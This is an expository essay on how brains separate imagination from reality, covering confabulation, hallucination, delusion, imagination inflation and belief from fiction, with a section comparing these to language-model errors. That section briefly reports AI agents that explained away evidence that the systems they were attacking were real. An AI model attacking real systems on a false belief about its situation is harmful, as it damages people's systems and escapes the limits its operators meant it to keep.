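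Total strength may also not be the only information the brain can use. *A neuronal basis for mental imagery* (Fleming and Dijkstra, 2026) discusses recordings from single neurons in people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes for treatment. The neurons were in the ventral temporal cortex, which includes the fusiform gyrus. About 40% of those that responded to particular objects became active again when the patients imagined those objects. Yet a computer program could tell from a small number of neurons whether a patient was seeing or imagining an object. This region therefore contains the information needed to separate the two, but nobody knows whether the rest of the brain uses it. Dijkstra, Morales and Peters contrast theories in which the brain has a dedicated signal for reality with theories in which it relies mainly on vividness.

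### Confidence does not reveal the error

If people knew that imagining a grating made them more likely to report seeing one, they could correct for this by being less confident in their "yes" answers. *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming, 2024) tested whether they do, in two experiments with 102 and 111 participants. People looked for a grating while imagining the same one, a different one or nothing, and rated their confidence after every answer.

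Imagining the same grating made people readier to answer "yes" in both experiments. The criterion fell from 0.22 to 0.01 in the first and from 0.35 to 0.23 in the second, with no significant change in sensitivity. A statistical model of the ratings suggested that confidence shifted along with the answers and did not correct for the bias. In the second experiment, people were more confident in their "yes" answers when imagining the same grating. Simpler tests on the first experiment's ratings were inconclusive, so the evidence for a complete lack of insight is moderate.

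The result makes sense if confidence depends on the same mixed signal as the answer. An image that pushes the total over the threshold would then also make the answer feel more certain. Confidence was an equally poor guide to imagined words in the word-pair experiment.

People had some awareness of the effect when asked in general terms. At the end of the second experiment, they rated how imagining the same grating had affected their answers, from 0 (much less likely to report a grating) to 100 (much more likely). The average was 68, so on the whole they judged the direction correctly. But people who gave higher ratings had not been significantly more affected. So a person can know that imagination misleads them and still not know which of their answers it has changed.

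### Why imagination shares a system with perception

Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, argue that keeping imagination and perception in separate parts of the brain would prevent us from confusing them but defeat the purpose of imagining. In one of their examples, you work out in your head whether a new couch will fit through the front door. To do this, you need to know how a couch looks from different angles and how its outline changes as it turns. You learned this from years of seeing and moving things, and the knowledge is built into your visual system.

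The brain could hold a complete second copy of that system just for imagining. This would work, but it would waste many neurons, and the copy would need all the connections that perception had learned. Copying only the scene in question would take fewer resources. Dijkstra and colleagues compare this to photographing the screen of a video game. The photograph shows where everything is, but you can't use it to find out what happens next, because the rules are still in the game.

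The remaining option is for imagination to reuse the perceptual system. It could then draw on everything that system has learned, but activity in the system would no longer be enough to show whether anything is actually present.

Rich detail is useful evidence that a picture is real rather than imagined, but detail comes in degrees and can mislead. It would be a sure sign of reality if imagination used only part of the system and produced shapes and positions without fine detail. Such an image would be enough to see whether a couch will fit, since its colour doesn't matter. But some uses of imagination depend on detail. Someone who got food poisoning may need to recall exactly how the meal looked and tasted to avoid similar food. People may also imagine the couch's colour even though they don't need it.

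Another possibility is that imagination has a mark of its own. The obvious candidate is the control signal from deciding to imagine something, which the discounting model used. But images often come to mind uninvited, without that signal, and perception can also involve deliberate control, as when someone searches a crowd for a friend's face. Using control to identify imagination would therefore cause mistakes in both directions.

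Dijkstra and colleagues conclude that the brain needs a flexible process that weighs detail, control and other evidence according to the task. Their proposal is close to the source-monitoring framework for memory. Their case against the simple solutions is stronger than their case for the flexible one, because they leave open how the brain would combine the evidence. They also haven't shown that every simple rule fails in practice. A rule that treats any signal above a certain strength as real may be right nearly all the time, because ordinary mental images are much weaker than ordinary sights.

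### When the simulation matches the data

Strength and detail help tell a mental image from a real picture only because mental images are imperfect copies. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* (Gershman, 2019) describes what happens as the copies improve, using an idea from machine learning in which engineers train two networks against each other. A *generator* produces simulated data, and a *discriminator* estimates whether the data it receives are real or simulated. Gershman suggests that the visual system works like the generator and a frontal region like the discriminator, but admits that the psychological part of the proposal is "rampantly speculative".

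Let x be sensory data, such as a pattern of light on the retina, and let z be a possible cause, such as a banana on a table. The discriminator receives a pair (x, z), which can arise in two ways:

- *From real data.* The senses deliver x, with a distribution P(x), and the generator infers a cause for it, with a distribution G(z|x). These pairs have the joint distribution R(x, z) = G(z|x)P(x).
- *From simulation.* The system picks a cause z from P(z), its prior distribution over causes, and the generator produces data to go with it, with a distribution G(x|z). These pairs have the joint distribution S(x, z) = G(x|z)P(z).

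The discriminator's output, D(x, z), is its estimate of the probability that a pair came from real data. Training adjusts both networks according to one objective:

min over G, max over D: E_R[log D(x, z)] + E_S[log(1 − D(x, z))]

E_R is an average over pairs from real data, and E_S is an average over simulated pairs. Training the discriminator raises the total by moving D towards 1 for real pairs and towards 0 for simulated pairs. Training the generator lowers the total by making the two kinds of pair harder to tell apart.

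For any fixed generator, it is possible to work out the best discriminator. For each pair, it must choose the D that maximises R log D + S log(1 − D). The maximum is where R/D = S/(1 − D), which gives:

D*(x, z) = R(x, z) / [R(x, z) + S(x, z)]

If a pair is three times as common in real data as in simulations, the best estimate of the probability that it is real is 0.75. Once the generator is perfect, every pair is equally common in both, so the best estimate is always 0.5. At that point, no discriminator with the same information can do better than chance, however well it is trained.

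Gershman uses this to explain why some guesses feel like seeing. In a room with patterned wallpaper, people feel that they see the pattern sharply even at the edge of their vision, where their eyes pick up little detail. They may be just as sure that the wallpaper continues behind their heads, but they don't feel that they see it there. On Gershman's account, the brain's simulation of the edge of vision is good enough to pass the discriminator, but its simulation of what is behind the head isn't.

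In this model, moving the threshold can reduce errors without making a person better at telling real experiences from simulated ones. If the simulations are perfect, someone who knows that 90% of their experiences are real can make fewer errors by always answering "real", but they will accept every simulation, and d' is still zero. To do better, they need evidence about where an experience came from as well as what it contains.

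Such evidence can come from acting on the world. Closing one's eyes removes a projected banana but need not remove an imagined one. It can also come from knowing what one has just been doing, though this is less reliable. Perky's subjects knew they were imagining a banana but didn't know that she was also projecting one.

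## Confabulation, hallucination and delusion

Brain injury or mental illness can disrupt a person's sense of what is real far more than any laboratory task. Doctors distinguish three main problems. *Confabulation* is a false memory or account that someone produces without intending to deceive. A *hallucination* is a perception of something that isn't there, most often a voice. A *delusion* is a false belief that someone keeps despite strong evidence against it. One person can have all three, but each seems to involve a different failure.

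### Acting on a memory from another time

*The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations* (Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod, 1996) describes a 58-year-old woman who was in hospital in Bern after a blood vessel burst in her brain. She had severe amnesia and thought the hospital was a house where she had several rooms. One morning she packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse, explaining that she had to look after her little boy, who had not eaten yet. Her son was over 30. She once walked out of a test session to watch her children, who she thought were playing on the terrace, and she regularly got upset when people told her that her children had grown up.

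Her concern for her child was normal, and her plan would have been normal for a mother with a hungry baby, but she was wrong about which part of her life was happening now.

Schnider (2003) describes similar patients. A tax accountant left the hospital because he thought a taxi was waiting to take him to a meeting with the county's financial director. A dentist repeatedly left to see patients at his clinic. Their ideas almost always came from real events or habits. The patients could notice evidence against their beliefs and still hold those beliefs. One man in Bern admitted that the view from the window didn't look like Bordeaux, but added, "I am not crazy, I know that I am in Bordeaux!"

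An old explanation is that people confabulate to fill embarrassing gaps in their memory. Schnider and colleagues tested this in a group of 16 patients with severe amnesia, six of whom had acted on their confabulations. They asked 15 questions about things that don't exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" On average, healthy people answered 0.8 of these, patients who had acted on their confabulations answered 3.2, and the other patients answered 1.1. The differences were not statistically significant. Of the five tested patients who had acted on their confabulations, two answered none of the questions, but two answered more than any healthy person, so gap-filling may still contribute to confabulation in some people.

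Schnider and colleagues concluded that false answers on a memory test and false beliefs that guide behaviour are separate disorders. The woman with the suitcase, who acted on false memories, added no false words when she recalled a word list. Another woman added 37, compared with about one for healthy people, yet she knew where she was and never acted on a false belief.

### The repeated picture test

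The researchers then looked for a test that could tell the two groups of patients apart. They showed people 120 drawings, one at a time, and asked after each whether it had already appeared in this series. Eight drawings recurred, for 40 repeats in all, and the rest appeared once. A person can do well just by noticing when a drawing looks familiar.

An hour later the patients repeated the test with the same drawings, but a different eight kept coming back. The researchers told them to forget the earlier series and report only repeats within the new one. Every drawing was now familiar, so familiarity no longer helped, and the patients had to sense whether their memory of a drawing belonged to the current series. If a drawing of a chair appeared for the first time in the new series, the right answer was "no", even though they had seen it an hour before.

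Schnider and colleagues measured how much worse people got from one run to the next:

(false alarms in run 2 / hits in run 2) − (false alarms in run 1 / hits in run 1)

For example, if someone recognises 36 repeats in each run and their false alarms rise from 4 to 18, their score is 18/36 − 4/36 = 0.39. Dividing by hits partly corrects for people who say "yes" too readily.

All five patients who had acted on confabulations and took this test scored higher than every other patient and every healthy person. The other patients did no worse than healthy people. As a group, the patients who confused reality recognised repeats in the first run about as well as the other patients, so they had stored the drawings. They had trouble telling which memories belonged to the present series.

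A group of five is small, but later work supports the result. Schnider followed eight patients over five years, and only those who stopped confabulating returned to normal on the second run. Scores on that run also correlated closely with how well patients knew the date, the place and why they were there, while first-run scores correlated much less. However, the test can fail when people remember nothing from the first run or answer strategically. One patient was so wary of the second run that he rejected every drawing. He showed the usual pattern once he knew that recognising repeats would also count.

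### Reality filtering

Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, proposes that the brain checks whether each memory or thought relates to the present and, if it doesn't, keeps it from guiding action. He calls this *reality filtering*. In patients without dementia or general confusion, the damage is in the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the base of the frontal lobes above the eyes, or in areas directly connected to it. The same region becomes active when healthy people do the repeated picture test.

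The filter seems to work very early. In recordings of healthy people's brain activity, drawings that were new to the second run produced a distinctive signal 200 to 300 milliseconds after they appeared, while signs of recognition came at about 400 to 600 milliseconds. Schnider concludes that the brain determines whether a memory concerns the present before the person recognises what it is. That would explain why patients are so sure, since an old memory already feels current when they recognise it.

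Schnider thinks the filter grew out of a much older ability called *extinction*, in which an animal stops responding to a cue that no longer brings a reward. Some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex fire when an expected reward fails to arrive, and monkeys with damage there keep choosing the old cue. The dentist similarly kept looking for patients who weren't there. In one experiment, people with amnesia had to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. Those who confused memories with present reality learned the rule as well as the others did, but had more trouble switching when the target moved to the other face.

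This account has some gaps. Schnider doesn't know why most people with a typical orbitofrontal injury never develop lasting confusion about reality, or why nearly all of the others eventually recover, though recovery can take many months.

Turner, Cipolotti and Shallice (2010), in *Spontaneous confabulation, temporal context confusion and reality monitoring*, raise a more direct objection. They gave the picture test to three patients who confabulated and got the same result as Schnider. But on another test of when things had happened, the patients' old memories did not intrude into the present. The three also tended to take imagined events for real ones, unlike patients who had the same type of burst blood vessel but did not confabulate. Turner and colleagues suspect that the three have a wider problem with judging where memories come from.

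Schnider has a partial answer. If a passing thought gets through the filter, the brain may store it as a real event, and the person may later remember it as one. Mistaking imagined events for real ones would then result from the faulty filter. He also says that the filter doesn't date memories, and that tests of whether people can work out a memory's source don't predict who will act on confabulations. Only three patients count as evidence against the picture test, so it remains the better predictor, but it may not measure exactly what Schnider thinks it does.

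Wishes may affect what people confabulate about. According to *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (2016), some researchers have found that confabulations tend to be pleasant and have proposed that motivation causes them. The paper found no effect of positive emotion on reality filtering. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (2015) notes that some patients produce dark and unpleasant confabulations. So a wish might help determine which memory comes to mind without causing the person to mistake it for the present.

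Fitzgerald reports in *Learn About Confabulation, Also Known as "Honest Lying"* that Schnider sees no need to correct a patient's confabulation if the patient is safe and it can't lead to dangerous behaviour. Schnider also recommends diaries to help patients keep track of what actually happened.

### Hearing one's own thoughts as a voice

Many people who hear voices still know what year it is. One explanation for the voices is that they are the person's own inner speech, which the person doesn't recognise as their own.

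The psychologist Chris Frith developed a version of this idea based on prediction. When someone speaks, the brain uses its command to the mouth to predict the sound. If the sound matches the prediction, the brain treats it as self-produced and responds to it less. Frith suggested that something similar happens with thoughts and inner speech, and that if the prediction is missing or faulty, the person experiences the words as coming from someone else.

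Richard Bentall emphasised judgement more. Healthy people tend to attribute their own words to an outside source, as in the word-pair experiment, and people who hallucinate may have a stronger tendency to do so. This *externalising bias* is like a shifted criterion, whereas Frith's account describes the loss of a signal that normally helps tell self from other. A person could have either problem or both.

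Simons and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of reality monitoring in schizophrenia, with 700 patients and 505 healthy people. Patients did worse in 19 of the 20. They could do worse for many reasons, including medication, so this result alone doesn't explain why some patients hear voices. Comparisons among patients are more informative. Patients with hallucinations mistook their own words or thoughts for something external more often than patients without hallucinations in all five studies that made this comparison. A 2013 meta-analysis by Brookwell, Bentall and Varese found the same tendency.

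If the externalising bias caused hallucinations in general, it should also appear in the roughly 1% of people who hear voices without having a diagnosis. Garrison, Moseley and colleagues (2017), in *Testing continuum models of psychosis*, screened 677 adults with a questionnaire on proneness to hallucination, then tested 25 with high scores and 22 with low scores. The high scorers were no worse at telling words they had seen from words they had imagined, and showed no greater externalising bias. A further experiment with 124 people found no link between proneness to hallucination and how well people remembered whether they had said something aloud or silently.

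The first experiment could have missed a modest difference in bias. The bias could be measured only when people made errors, so the researchers had to leave out 8 participants in one comparison and 15 in another. An earlier study of students found a stronger bias in those prone to hallucination. Still, the evidence for the bias is much better in patients than in healthy people who hear voices. Simons and colleagues suggest that hallucinations may arise in more than one way.

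### A fold in the frontal lobe

People may differ in reality monitoring partly because of how their brains develop before birth. The *paracingulate sulcus* is a groove near the front of the brain, on the inner surface of each hemisphere. It is one of the last folds to form before birth and is prominent in only about half of people. Healthy adults who lack it on both sides are less accurate at remembering whether they saw or imagined something.

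In 2015 Jane Garrison and colleagues examined brain scans from 153 people, including patients with schizophrenia who had hallucinated and patients who had not. They measured the paracingulate sulcus, a fold towards the front of the brain, and found that each centimetre reduction in its length was associated with a 19.9% higher likelihood of hallucinations. This held whichever sense the hallucinations involved, which suggests that the fold affects a general ability to judge what is real rather than hearing or vision specifically.

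Doctors could not diagnose an individual from the length of this fold. If the 19.9% refers to odds, a patient with a 50% chance of having hallucinated would have about a 55% chance if the fold were one centimetre shorter. Many healthy people also have a short fold or none. But the fold forms so early that hallucinations probably didn't shorten it.

### Expecting a sound and hearing it

Another account of hallucination starts from the brain's expectations about the outside world. Perception combines what the senses deliver with what the brain already expects, and gives more weight to whichever seems more reliable. In a simple form:

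percept = (P × expectation + S × evidence) / (P + S)

P and S are the weights, or *precisions*, of the expectation and the evidence. Suppose someone expects a tone in a silent room, and let 1 mean a tone and 0 mean silence. If P is 1 and S is 4, the percept is 0.2, close to silence. If P rises to 6 and S stays at 4, the percept is 0.6, and the person may hear a tone.

Lowering S to about 0.67 while leaving P at 1 also gives 0.6. *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* (2018) discusses both possibilities, that the brain gives too much weight to its expectations or too little to its senses. Only the ratio of the weights affects the percept, so a hallucination alone isn't enough to tell which weight has changed.

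Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017), in *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, tested the idea by teaching people to expect a sound. They recruited four groups, so that they could separate hearing voices from being ill:

| | Seeking treatment | Not seeking treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Hears voices | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Doesn't hear voices | Group 3 | Group 4 |

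*Computerized Assessment of Psychosis Risk* describes the procedure, in which researchers first measured how loud a tone had to be for each person to detect it. Participants then saw a checkerboard together with a tone, which at first was usually loud enough to hear. Over 12 blocks of 30 trials, more and more of the checkerboards appeared without a tone. On each trial, participants pressed a button to say whether they had heard a tone, and held it down longer the more confident they were.

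People in every group had *conditioned hallucinations*, meaning they confidently reported hearing tones that the researchers had not played. Those who heard voices in daily life had them significantly more often, whether or not they were seeking treatment.

Powers and colleagues then fitted a mathematical model to each person's answers. The model represents three of the person's beliefs: whether a tone is present now, how strongly checkerboards and tones go together, and how quickly that link is changing. It also estimates how much weight the person gives to expectation compared with the sound itself. People who heard voices gave more weight to expectation. People who sought treatment differed from people who didn't in other parts of the model and in brain activity, so hearing a voice and needing help for it may have partly different causes.

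Participants may never have heard anything and simply guessed "yes" when they saw a checkerboard. The model can't easily rule this out because it works from their answers. Martin, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations*, point to brain scans in which the missing tones activated regions that respond to real ones. This is evidence against pure guessing, but imagining a sight also activates visual regions, so the scans don't prove that the tones seemed to come from outside.

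Several groups have repeated the main result. *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* (2022) reports stronger conditioned hallucinations in people at high risk of psychosis. Martin and colleagues cite a version of the experiment that used images, in which people prone to hallucinations were more susceptible to the effect.

Martin and colleagues ran their own version of the experiment online with 447 people, replacing the checkerboard with pictures of spiders or flowers. People updated their beliefs faster when they found the pictures more threatening. Proneness to hallucination had almost no correlation with how loud a tone had to be for people to detect it. So people prone to hallucination did not simply have worse hearing, which could have made them rely more on what they expected to hear.

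It is less clear which expectations matter. *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech* (2026) notes that in some studies, people prone to hallucination seemed to have a general expectation of hearing speech in noise, and did not rely more than others on what the experimenter had taught them. A general expectation would fit the voices people hallucinate in everyday life better than a learned link between a checkerboard and a tone.

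Prediction has nearly opposite roles in these two explanations. In Frith's, the brain fails to predict its own words, so they seem foreign. In the other, the brain predicts an outside sound so strongly that the person hears it. Both could be true, since the predictions are about different things. A person might expect to hear a hostile voice and also fail to recognise its words as their own inner speech.

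### Why an odd experience becomes a belief

People with *Capgras delusion* believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. They recognise the face, but it seems not to produce the usual emotional response. In the much rarer opposite case, *Fregoli delusion*, people find strangers familiar and believe that these strangers are people they know in disguise.

Max Coltheart and others developed the *two-factor theory*, in which two things must go wrong. The person has an odd experience, such as a husband's face feeling like a stranger's, and fails to reject the far-fetched explanation it suggests. The best evidence is that people can have the first problem without the second. Gershman describes some patients with damage low in the frontal lobes who recognise familiar faces, but whose skin shows none of the usual response to them. They don't believe anyone has been replaced.

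Gershman also gives Ryan McKay's objection to the theory. If patients can't take in evidence against their delusion, it is hard to see how they took in the odd experience that started it. McKay suggested instead that they favour the explanation that best accounts for the experience and neglect how unlikely that explanation was beforehand.

Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose the odds that an impostor has replaced a husband are one in a million, and the strange feeling is 900 times more likely with an impostor than with the real husband. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the experience are:

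(1 / 1,000,000) × 900 = 0.0009

That is still less than one in a thousand, so a careful person would look for another explanation. Someone who ignored the starting odds would put the odds at 900 to 1 in favour of an impostor.

*One-factor theories* try to explain delusions without a separate fault in evaluation. In the predictive version, the brain sends error signals when the world doesn't match its expectations. If these signals are too strong or come at the wrong times, ordinary events seem strange and important. The person looks for an explanation, and a delusion provides one. The delusion then becomes an expectation itself and affects how the person interprets later events.

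In the same example, the feeling comes back every time the husband walks in. If the person counts each meeting as fresh evidence, the odds of an impostor reach 0.81 to 1 after the second meeting and 729 to 1 after the third. This calculation is correct only if the meetings are independent, and they aren't, because one brain injury causes the feeling every time. A one-factor theorist has to explain why the person doesn't consider, or can't accept, that an injury might be causing the feeling, without reintroducing a second fault.

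People who have the odd experience but no delusion are also a problem for one-factor theories. A defender can reply that a missing skin response isn't the same as a powerful feeling that one's husband is a stranger. That reply works less well for another group Gershman mentions, people who don't become deluded even though strangers' faces seem highly familiar to them. The defender would have to show that their experience is weaker than that of people with delusions, or different in some other way.

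So the two-factor theory accounts for these patients better, but it doesn't explain where the odd experience comes from. Predictive theories offer a possible explanation. Gershman's model also requires two faults: the generator produces abnormal content, and the discriminator accepts it as real.

The theories of delusion and hallucination are also in some tension. In McKay's theory, a deluded person gives too little weight to prior beliefs, while the person in the tone experiment gives them too much. Many people with schizophrenia have both delusions and hallucinations. Perhaps the two faults affect different levels, so that these people give too much weight to expectations about sounds and too little to general knowledge about the world. But a theory that allows expectations to be either too strong or too weak is hard to test unless it specifies in advance which will happen.

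### What "hallucination" means for a language model

People use "hallucinate" much more broadly for language models, usually to mean that a model states something false. A model that gives the wrong year for a battle may have learned too little about the battle or picked up the error from its training data. It need not have confused its own output with something from outside, so many of these errors are not failures of reality monitoring.

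A made-up book reference is closer to confabulation. *Stranger than Fiction* (2017) describes Henry, a man with frontal damage who says he has been married for four months, though he has been married for 30 years. Asked how he already has four children, he says they are adopted. This is also false, but he believes his answers and has no wish to deceive. A model can similarly produce a plausible falsehood and then another to support it, though it is much less clear that the model believes what it writes. A model that readily wrote a biography of Princess Lolita would also differ from most of Schnider's patients, who didn't invent answers about her.

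A model resembles the woman with the suitcase more closely when it acts on an outdated fact, for example by writing to an official who left office after its training ended. If nothing in its context gives the date, the model is more like a traveller who has been away and missed the news. The resemblance is stronger if the context gives the date and the model still treats the old facts as current, because the woman was also surrounded by evidence about the present. Even then, the model may only need a clearer reminder, which did not help her.

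Some of the models' errors in the word-pair experiment resemble errors that have been used to explain hallucination. A model that attributes its own word to the user makes the same kind of mistake as a person with an externalising bias. When a model copies "needle" as "pin", expectation may be overriding its input, as in someone who hears a tone that isn't there. But the similarity is in how information gets mixed up. A person who hallucinates a voice has an experience, often a frightening one, and nothing in the models' answers shows that they have anything like it.

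Of the three terms, delusion is the hardest to apply to AI. Some AI agents explained away evidence that the systems they were attacking were real, after people had told them they were in a simulation. This looks like a failure to evaluate a belief, but someone who trusts false information from a usually reliable source isn't deluded. Delusions can also last for years and through many conversations, while a model's mistaken belief about its situation may last only as long as its context.

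A model that repeats fan fiction as fact doesn't fit any of the three conditions well. It repeats what a real text said but gives too little weight to the kind of text it was, a mistake that healthy readers can also make.

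## How imagining an event or reading a novel changes belief

Imagining something can affect what people believe long after they stop imagining it. In 1996 Maryanne Garry, Charles Manning, Elizabeth Loftus and Steven Sherman gave 38 college students a list of 40 childhood events, such as breaking a window with one's hand. The students rated how sure they were that each event had happened to them, from 1 (definitely did not happen) to 8 (definitely did). Two weeks later they imagined four of eight target events that people tend to rate as unlikely. The experimenters then pretended to have misplaced the questionnaires and asked the students to rate the events again.

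*Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* (Brewin and Andrews, 2016) reports results for events that the students had first rated 4 or lower. Confidence ratings rose for 34% of the events they had imagined and 25% of those they hadn't. Psychologists call this extra rise in confidence *imagination inflation*. Ratings jumped to 8 for only six of the 112 imagined events and two of the 119 others.

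A higher rating doesn't mean that someone remembers the event. People are sure that they were born, though nobody remembers it. Researchers can also mistake a belief for a memory. Brewin and Andrews describe a study in which two-thirds of participants seemed to remember nonexistent footage of the assassination of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn. When the researchers asked more closely, they found that 80% of these answers expressed only a belief, not a recollection.

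### Whether the ratings would have risen anyway

The students became more confident about a quarter of the unlikely events without imagining them. Some of that rise comes from *regression to the mean*. Suppose someone usually rates an event 3, but might answer 2, 3 or 4 on any given day. Researchers who select low ratings will catch many such people on a day when they answered 2, and those people will tend to give a higher rating next time.

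In 2001 Kathy Pezdek and Rebecca Eddy argued that this accounted for the whole effect. They repeated the experiment with 43 students and 32 older adults. Low ratings tended to rise and high ratings tended to fall, whether or not people had imagined the events. Ratings that started low rose by an average of 1.13 points with imagining and 0.68 without, and they found no significant effect of imagining. They also reasoned that older adults should be more susceptible, since they are worse at telling what they saw from what they imagined, but the two age groups did not differ.

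Garry and her colleagues replied that regression should raise the ratings of imagined and unimagined events equally, so it can't explain a difference between them. In Pezdek and Eddy's own data, ratings rose for 39% of the unlikely events that people had imagined and 25% of those they hadn't, a slightly larger gap than in the original experiment. As for age, one of the events was finding a ten-dollar bill in a parking lot, which may have seemed too implausible to the older participants. They had been children in the Depression, when ten dollars was worth about $120 in 2000 money and there were few cars.

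The reply is right about the logic, and later studies support it. Brewin and Andrews found that, in nine data sets with a significant effect of imagining, ratings of unimagined events had risen in five and fallen in four. If regression were the main cause, those ratings should have risen nearly every time. This check is weaker than it looks, because a study is more likely to find a significant effect if its ratings of unimagined events happen to fall. But the comparison between imagined and unimagined events doesn't depend on this check.

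### A small but repeatable effect

Brewin and Andrews collected 19 sets of data, 17 of which had a valid test. Eleven of those 17 showed a significant effect of imagining on belief. Average ratings from before and after imagining were available for 14 sets. In 13 of these, imagining added one point or less to the average, which stayed in the lower half of the scale. So most of these experiments made people less sure that an event had not happened, but did not convince them that it had.

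A larger recent experiment, reported in *Memory distrust and imagination inflation* (Dudek and Polczyk, 2025), found much the same. The researchers told 279 participants in Poland that they were practising a technique for controlling dreams. Participants' confidence rose by 0.74 points for events they had imagined and 0.18 for events they had not imagined. The researchers had published their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data, so they are less likely to have found the effect by trying many analyses.

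Imagining an event might also bring back a true memory of it. Brewin and Andrews suspect this happened in the one study with a much larger effect, where average ratings of imagined events rose from about 2 to 5.5. Its events included giving someone a gift for no special reason, which most people have probably done and could easily overlook on a first reading. Mazzoni and Memon, in *Imagination can create false autobiographical memories*, avoided this problem by asking people to imagine having a skin sample taken from their little finger, a medical procedure that doctors in their country had never used. Confidence that it had happened still rose, but by less than half a point.

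Imagining an event can change people's beliefs more when someone they trust also tells them that it happened. Brewin and Andrews found that in experiments using false testimony from relatives or doctored photographs, an average of 47% of participants had some recollection of the invented event, but only 15% were likely to have a full memory of it. Earlier articles had put the rate of false memories at almost 40%. Much of the disagreement is over how to count someone who pictures the event but isn't sure that the picture is a memory.

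The event's plausibility also matters. *Psychologists implant false beliefs to understand how human memory fails* (Dolan, 2026) reports an experiment with 103 people who had denied both losing a toy and almost drowning as children. A week later, the researchers told them that one of these events had happened and had them imagine it vividly. Up to 52% of those told they had lost a toy came to believe it, compared with 10% of those told they had almost drowned. These groups had only 25 and 30 people, and some people in the first group may have correctly remembered losing a toy.

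### Remembering an action that never took place

Researchers can rarely check what happened in someone's childhood, so Goff and Roediger, in *Imagination inflation for action events* (1998), created the events themselves. People heard simple instructions such as "Break the toothpick". They carried out some of the actions, imagined others and only heard the rest. In a second session, between ten minutes and two weeks later, they imagined actions, some of them new, one, three or five times each. Finally, they picked out the actions from the first session and said whether they had performed, imagined or only heard each one.

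The more often people imagined an action in the second session, the more often they wrongly remembered performing it in the first, even if the action had not come up in that session. They said outright that they had performed the action, which is stronger evidence of false memory than a small change on a scale from 1 to 8.

Imagining an unusual action can also lead people to remember performing it. *Do you remember proposing marriage to the Pepsi machine?* describes a walk around a campus on which people performed some actions and imagined others, including the one in the title. Two weeks later, some remembered performing actions they had imagined only once. But breaking a toothpick and proposing to a vending machine are both brief and harmless, so these results don't show that people would as readily come to remember committing a crime.

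### Familiarity and source confusion

Psychologists have proposed two main explanations. In the first, *source confusion*, the person remembers imagined details and mistakes them for details of a real event, as the source-monitoring framework predicts. In the second, *misattributed familiarity*, imagining an event makes it come to mind more easily later. Because it feels familiar, the person concludes that it probably happened, without necessarily remembering any details.

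There is some evidence for each explanation. People often see their older memories from the outside, as if watching themselves, so a childhood event imagined from the outside should be easier to confuse with a real memory. Two experiments in Brewin and Andrews's review compared the two viewpoints and found that confidence in the event rose significantly only when people imagined it from the outside. Stefanie Sharman and colleagues found that people also grew more confident after explaining how a childhood event could have happened. Familiarity explains this result more easily, since nobody had asked them to picture the event in detail.

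Dudek and Polczyk tried to counteract both causes. Some participants imagined the events through their own eyes, to make the images less like old memories. Some judged how plausible each event was for a typical Pole before giving their second ratings, so that they had another explanation for why the events felt familiar. Among participants whose trust in their own memory the researchers had not tried to change, ratings for imagined events rose by an average of 1.15 points with neither measure, 0.63 with one and 0.40 with both. Only the difference between using neither measure and using both was statistically significant.

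The researchers had falsely told the remaining participants that they had done badly on a memory test. In this group the measures made no significant difference, and the rise was slightly larger with both measures than with neither. People who doubt their memory might benefit less from such help, but the effect of the measures did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the apparent difference could be due to chance.

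### Learning facts from stories

Readers of a novel rarely think its events happened to them, but they may still pick up false beliefs about the world. Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger tested this in 2003 with short stories that mentioned facts in passing, some correctly and some incorrectly. Reading the stories made people more likely to give the stories' answers on a later general knowledge test, whether those answers were right or wrong. Readers also tended to think they had known these answers before the experiment.

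In later experiments by Marsh and Lisa Fazio, warning readers that the stories might contain errors did little to help. Readers still repeated many of the errors, though they repeated fewer when they had to check each sentence for errors as they read. After a general warning, readers still have to find the errors themselves, and most people following a plot probably don't stop to check facts about geography.

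Prior knowledge doesn't always protect people from believing false claims in fiction either. *Memory of Fictional Information* (Gander, Szita and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which people knew they were reading fiction but still came to believe that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. Many of them would presumably have named the Pacific if asked beforehand.

Stories can become more persuasive with time. In a 2007 experiment, Markus Appel and Tobias Richter had people read a story whose characters made false claims about the real world, then compared their beliefs with those of people who read an unrelated story. The false claims affected beliefs more two weeks later than immediately after reading. Readers were less certain of their beliefs just after the story, but their certainty had returned to normal two weeks later.

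Psychologists call such a delayed rise a *sleeper effect*. The usual explanation is that people at first discount a claim because they remember it came from a story, then forget the source faster than they forget the claim. If so, a test immediately after reading will underestimate how much people eventually take from fiction. But one experiment can't establish how common the effect is, and the delay alone doesn't prove that readers had forgotten the source.

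### Whether understanding means believing

Marsh's readers may have accepted the errors for a more basic reason. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people can't understand a statement without first accepting it, if only for a moment. He took the idea from the philosopher Spinoza and contrasted it with that of Descartes:

- *Descartes:* people first understand a statement, and then decide whether to accept or reject it.
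- *Spinoza:* people accept a statement as part of understanding it, and may then reject it in a second step, which takes effort.

If someone is interrupted before deciding whether to believe a statement, Descartes's account predicts that they will have no opinion about it, whether it is true or false. Spinoza's account predicts that they will believe it, so interruptions should cause people to take false statements for true ones, but not the reverse.

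Gilbert and his colleagues first tested this in 1990. People read statements about the meanings of words in an unfamiliar language, each followed by a signal that it was true or false. On some trials they also had to respond to a tone just after the signal. These interruptions made them more likely to remember false statements as true, but not true statements as false.

In a 1993 experiment, people read reports of two robberies in which true statements were in black and false ones in red, and all of them knew what the colours meant. The false statements made a crime sound worse for some readers and less serious for others. Some readers also had to watch for a particular digit among numbers on the screen. Readers with this extra task recommended prison sentences of about 11 years if the false statements had made the crime sound worse and about 6 if they had made it sound milder. The difference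 was only about a year for readers without the task.

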